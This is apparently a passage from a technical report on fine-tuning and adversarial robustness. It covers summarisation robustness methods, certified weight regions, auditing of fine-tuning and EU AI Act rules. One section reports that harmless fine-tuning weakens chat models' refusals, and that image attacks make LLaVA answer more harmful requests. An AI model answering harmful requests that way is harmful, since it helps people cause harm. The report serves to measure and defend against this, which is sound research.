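The 0.3% for BART is the average size of the three changes, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Li and colleagues report 0.12%, apparently because a gain and a loss partly cancel. Their lower figure makes the improvement over SMART look larger than it is.

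For Mistral-7B, the corrections under S²R² were one-eighth the size of those under SMART, but the meaning of the summaries changed slightly more. So small weight updates do not guarantee stable answers, just as training fewer weights did not guarantee robustness in image classifiers. Li and colleagues likewise present the size of the corrections as a way to help explain generalisation, not as a certificate.

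The better evidence for S²R² comes from articles unlike the training data. When BART models trained on news summarised biomedical papers, the change in meaning was 0.19 with S²R², 0.33 with SMART and 0.63 with R3F. Even on news articles like those used in training, paraphrases still caused a change of 0.45 with S²R², compared with about 0.07 for typos or synonyms.

All three methods in this comparison aim for robustness, so the results show which works best but not whether fine-tuning made the models less stable. Testing that would require giving the same altered articles to each original model, a version with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and a version with robust fine-tuning. The original would need instructions for the task, and its lower-quality summaries could complicate the comparison, as low clean accuracy does for classifiers.

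### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers first showed in 2023 that later fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken this behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that instruction tuning causes such damage in both language models and vision-language models as a reason to consider adversarial training in LLaVA's second stage.

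The explanation may be similar to the one for clean fine-tuning of image classifiers. Harmless training data may contain no requests that the model should refuse, so the model can stop refusing such requests without increasing the training loss.

Weakened refusal after fine-tuning resembles a loss of adversarial robustness, but the two are tested differently. Weakened refusal can show up in response to an ordinary request, without any carefully altered input. Perturbation budgets and certified radii therefore don't measure it, and a model with a very robust image encoder can still answer harmful requests.

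Schlarmann and colleagues' tests of LLaVA illustrate the difference. They gave the model 40 harmful requests, each with an image, and counted the harmful answers:

| Image encoder | Unaltered image | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| TeCoA | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE | 13 | 15 | 23 |

At 16/255, the robust encoders prevented nearly all of the increase in harmful answers that the attack caused. They did not reduce the 12 to 14 harmful answers that LLaVA gave with unaltered images. Those answers depend on the language model and its training, though the test does not show how many LLaVA's own fine-tuning caused. Schlarmann and colleagues call these results preliminary, since better attacks might succeed more often. Malik and colleagues also found that robust encoders reduced toxic output under image attacks without being trained to do so.

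To measure the effect of fine-tuning on refusal, developers can give the model the same harmful requests before and after training, with the same system instructions and the same rules for judging answers. They should include harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything, or gives irrelevant replies, would otherwise look safe. With only 40 requests, a rise from 12 harmful answers to 16 could easily be chance, so a useful test needs several hundred. Even then, the result is only an average over the requests tested, and other wordings may get different answers.

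## What a guarantee on the base model tells a downstream user

A pretrained model's documentation may include a robust accuracy, a certified accuracy or a Lipschitz constant. These figures describe the original model. How far they apply to an adapted version depends on what the downstream developer changed and how the provider obtained the figures.

In the table, "old radii" means the original model's certified radii. The first row assumes that the encoder's weights and normalisation statistics both stay fixed.

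| Change | Attack tests | Weight-specific proof | Lipschitz bound on the encoder | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head | Holds: sensitivity score on the same images. Recompute: robust accuracy. Lost: old robust accuracy. | Holds: feature ranges for images already checked. Recompute: the step through the head. Lost: old radii. | Holds: the bound. Recompute: leads between classes and distances between the head's rows. Lost: old radii. | Holds: the theorem. Recompute: the votes. Lost: old radii. |
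| Low-rank adapter in the encoder | Holds: nothing. Recompute: sensitivity score and robust accuracy. Lost: both old figures. | Holds: ranges before the first changed layer. Recompute: everything after it. Lost: old radii. | Holds: constants of unchanged layers. Recompute: constants of changed layers, their product and the leads. Lost: the old bound. | Holds: the theorem. Recompute: the votes, or the rate of disagreement with the old model if the classes are the same. Lost: old radii. |
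| All weights | Holds: nothing. Recompute: sensitivity score and robust accuracy. Lost: both old figures. | Holds: nothing. Recompute: the whole proof. Lost: ranges and radii. | Holds: the bound, but only if the layers enforce it for all weights. Recompute: the leads, and otherwise every constant. Lost: old radii, and usually the bound. | Holds: the theorem. Recompute: the votes. Lost: old radii. |
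| New input distribution, same weights | Holds: results on the old distribution. Recompute: both figures on new images. Lost: any forecast for the new images. | Holds: proofs for images already checked. Recompute: a proof for each new image. Lost: old certified accuracy as a forecast. | Holds: the bound, for every input. Recompute: the leads. Lost: old certified accuracy as a forecast. | Holds: radii for images already certified. Recompute: votes for each new image. Lost: old certified accuracy as a forecast. |

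Most adaptations combine two of these changes. For example, a developer who trains a new head for medical scans also has new inputs, so the first and last rows both apply.

The smoothing theorem holds for any weights, so it doesn't establish how robust the fine-tuned model is. The provider contributes a backbone that handles noisy inputs well. The developer can measure how much of that ability remains after fine-tuning only by taking new votes from the fine-tuned model's predictions on noisy copies of each input.

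Attack results for the original model are a reason to try a backbone, not a forecast of how robust the adapted model will be.

### Certifying permitted updates in advance

All this rechecking happens after the model has changed. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead certify a region of weights before any fine-tuning. Every update that ends inside the region is guaranteed to keep a specified property, whatever data or training algorithm produced it.

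Let θ be the current weights and φ a score that is lower for better behaviour, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If δ is the highest acceptable average, the region T must contain θ, be connected and satisfy

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

A region containing only θ meets this condition but permits no updates, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a large one. Finding the largest region is intractable when it can have any shape, so they mainly use boxes, which give each weight its own permitted interval. They apply bound propagation to ranges of weights instead of ranges of pixel values.

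For example, suppose an image has two features, 2 and 1, and the correct class leads by 2a − b, where a and b are weights in the head. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the lead is 1.5. If a can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and b anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the smallest lead is 2 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9, so every head with weights in these ranges classifies the image correctly.

Suppose fine-tuning would set a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, which would give a lead of −0.2 and a wrong answer. The method projects these weights onto the box by moving each one to the nearest permitted value. That raises a to 0.8, leaves b at 0.6 and restores a lead of 1.0.

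Projection is easy for a developer who trains ordinary weights, but it suits LoRA less well because limiting each entry of a low-rank correction separately generally destroys its low rank. Any method that ends inside the region preserves the guarantee, so the developer could instead scale down the whole correction until it fits.

#### Finding a useful region

The search for a box alternates between enlarging the intervals and raising a penalty when the worst-case score exceeds δ. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability of the correct class as a smooth substitute. A final check bounds the true accuracy over the whole box.

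That check uses a sample of images, so it needs a margin of error, which again comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a 5% chance of failure, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1.2 with 10,000, provided those images were not used to choose the box.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the largest box was not the most useful one, because the search kept widening the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while weights that mattered for the next task could barely change. They therefore save several boxes during the search and let the developer choose between them during fine-tuning.

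#### Experiments and their size

The largest network they certified in full had two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer, and it learned handwritten digits two at a time. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 on two classes, then froze its backbone and updated only what came after it. The method was generally competitive with established techniques for reducing forgetting. In telling animals from vehicles, it was more accurate than those techniques, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than what those techniques achieved in practice.

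For text, the method certified linear layers on top of frozen embeddings from commercial and open models. In one test, each layer was first trained to detect hate speech in one dataset and then adapted to five others. Another test adapted a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. Both gave useful lower bounds on accuracy for the original task, but neither updated the foundation models.

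Protecting the old task can make the new one hard to learn. In a two-step digit test, a model confined to a box of allowed weights chosen without regard to the next task reached only 20% accuracy on that task. With a sample of the next task's data, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues identified the weights it needed, froze 82.5% of the weights and gave the rest more room. Accuracy rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs. Without such data, the best choice of frozen weights gave 39%. The guarantee holds for any future data, but a provider who does not know what users will train on may leave them little room to learn.

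The computation was modest at this size. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

#### Limits on scale and on the promise

Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Small ranges in early layers grow as they propagate to the output, so in a deep network the certified intervals for those layers may shrink to almost nothing. The method would then amount to freezing the backbone and allowing limited changes near the head.

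All the experiments certified clean accuracy on the original task, so a region certified for 90% clean accuracy could include weights with no adversarial robustness. The same arithmetic could cover attacks if the features, like the weights, were allowed to vary within a range. If an attacker can move each feature in the worked case by 0.3, the smallest lead over the box falls from 0.9 to 0.8 × 1.7 − 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.45. If the attacker can move each feature by 0.6, the smallest lead is zero and the proof fails, although the original weights would still have a lead of 0.6. Certifying robustness would therefore require a smaller box, and nobody knows how small for a large network.

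Even that certificate would cover only the original task. A user who adapts a classifier from photographs to medical scans would know that it still resists attacks on photographs. Certifying its robustness on scans in advance would require labelled scans and a model that already classifies them well.

### What a provider could publish

Most users will have to test the adapted model themselves. A provider could make this much easier by publishing a few details that robustness claims often depend on:

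- A cryptographic hash of the weights and normalisation statistics. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so users can confirm that the published figures refer to their copy.
- The conditions of each attack test, including the attack, norm, budget, image size and number of images. Without the image size, for instance, users can't tell how an ℓ2 budget compares with their own.
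- Sensitivity scores on several public datasets, with the code that computed them. Users can then score their own unlabelled images and compare. A score far above the published ones is a warning, and it is available before anyone trains a head.
- A Lipschitz constant for each layer, with its norm and the method of calculation. Users who change one layer can then update the product, and they can see whether each constant is a proved upper limit or only an estimate.
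- The noise levels used in pretraining, for users who plan to apply smoothing.
- The layers whose features the robust pretraining covered, since a head that reads other layers may not inherit the protection.

A provider that keeps its weights private could offer a certification interface like the one in REaaS. Users would still need to test the finished model by attacking it, including with attacks built on the backbone if it is public.

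### Auditing the fine-tuning itself

Many companies fine-tune proprietary models through a cloud service and never see the weights. They can't tell whether a frozen backbone stayed frozen, so they don't know whether a Lipschitz bound on it still applies. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system that lets a customer check whether the service used the agreed data, base model and training settings.

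AFTune divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. It works in three stages:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before training.
2. During training, the provider stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. These include activations, gradients, weights and the optimiser's internal state.
3. The customer later picks blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider cannot tamper with, recomputes them and compares the results with the stored values. It returns only the verdict, so the weights stay private.

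Because only small blocks are checked, the whole model doesn't have to fit in the protected memory. Cryptographic proofs of the entire computation would offer stronger assurance, but Jin and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove the generation of one token by a 13-billion-parameter model.

The assurance depends on how many blocks the customer samples. If 5% of blocks are faulty, a customer who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty block. If only one block in 10,000 is faulty, that chance falls to about 0.6%.

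An audit of this kind could also show which layers changed. If a layer's weights have the same hash before and after training, they are identical, and a Lipschitz constant computed for that layer still holds. A different hash shows that the weights changed but not by how much. To update the bound, the provider would also have to compute the layer's new spectral norm inside the protected environment.

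A successful audit does not show that the model is robust. If the customer orders clean fine-tuning of all the weights and the service does exactly that, every check passes, even if the model loses nearly all its resistance to attack. Jin and colleagues designed AFTune to verify the fine-tuning process, so the model's behaviour has to be tested separately.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

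The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), another organisation that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

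The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps), the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that does not.

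An organisation above the threshold must document its modification, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to carry it too, and the organisation takes on the extra duties for such models, including risk assessment.

Few organisations are likely to be affected. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15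 million.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, finds no rule on who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. It interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes that someone else made. A company that builds the modified model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system.

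### Why the compute threshold does not track robustness

Fine-tuning can destroy robustness with far less than a third of the original compute. Training a network on ImageNet for 90 epochs processes about 115 million images. Fine-tuning it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs processes one million, less than 1% as many. At the same image size, fine-tuning would take about 770 epochs to use a third of the original compute. Adversarial pretraining takes several times more compute than standard training, so clean fine-tuning would be an even smaller share of it.

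Fine-tuning can also increase robustness. FARE made CLIP far more robust using about 0.2% of the original training compute.

A fine-tuning method that uses more compute can do less damage to the pretrained model. In Zhao and Bagchi's timings, adversarially training a new head took more than five times as long as clean fine-tuning of the whole network, but only the clean fine-tuning changed the backbone.

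The Commission chose compute as a sign that a model's general abilities or systemic risk had changed. It did not design the threshold to detect changes in robustness, which it does not list among its criteria. Many of the models in robustness research also fall outside these rules. The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model requires more than 10²³ FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, images or video, which an ordinary image classifier does not have.

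Measuring behaviour directly would be more informative. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, proposes two ways to do this. One compares the capability levels of the original and modified models across broad areas. The other compares their answers to individual questions and adjusts for agreement by chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first for general-purpose models, but it could miss a loss of robustness in a model that keeps its capabilities on ordinary inputs. The second could detect that loss if regulators included attacked inputs, with new attacks designed for the modified model.

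Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that would let a provider predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues are a partial answer, because they limit where the weights may end up instead of how much training takes place. So far, these regions work only for small networks and final layers.

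#### High-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used as safety components of products, address robustness more directly. They require it, along with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. A fine-tuning run that removes a system's robustness could therefore count as a substantial modification, however little compute it uses.

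These rules do not apply yet. After amendments in 2026, most will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CERRE's think-tank paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification.

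The Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider specified and assessed those changes in advance. A certified region of weights could serve as such a specification if the certificate covered robustness as well as accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest something similar for medical devices in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration allows planned updates that developers have shown to be safe beforehand.

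#### Proposals for other rules

*The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a legal test that combines compute with other criteria. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses two further options. Regulators could require those who modify a model to test it for new dangerous capabilities, or require the original developer to add safeguards and restrict certain modifications.

Requiring whoever modifies a model to test it would reveal lost robustness only if the rules also required attack tests with a stated norm and budget. Such tests could be easy to run on an image classifier, since AutoAttack is public, but there is no equally accepted test for open-ended text. The original developer could restrict how the model is fine-tuned, but those restrictions would be hard to enforce once the weights are public. They would be more practical when customers fine-tune through a cloud service,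 where the provider can freeze layers or project every update onto a permitted region before releasing the fine-tuned model.
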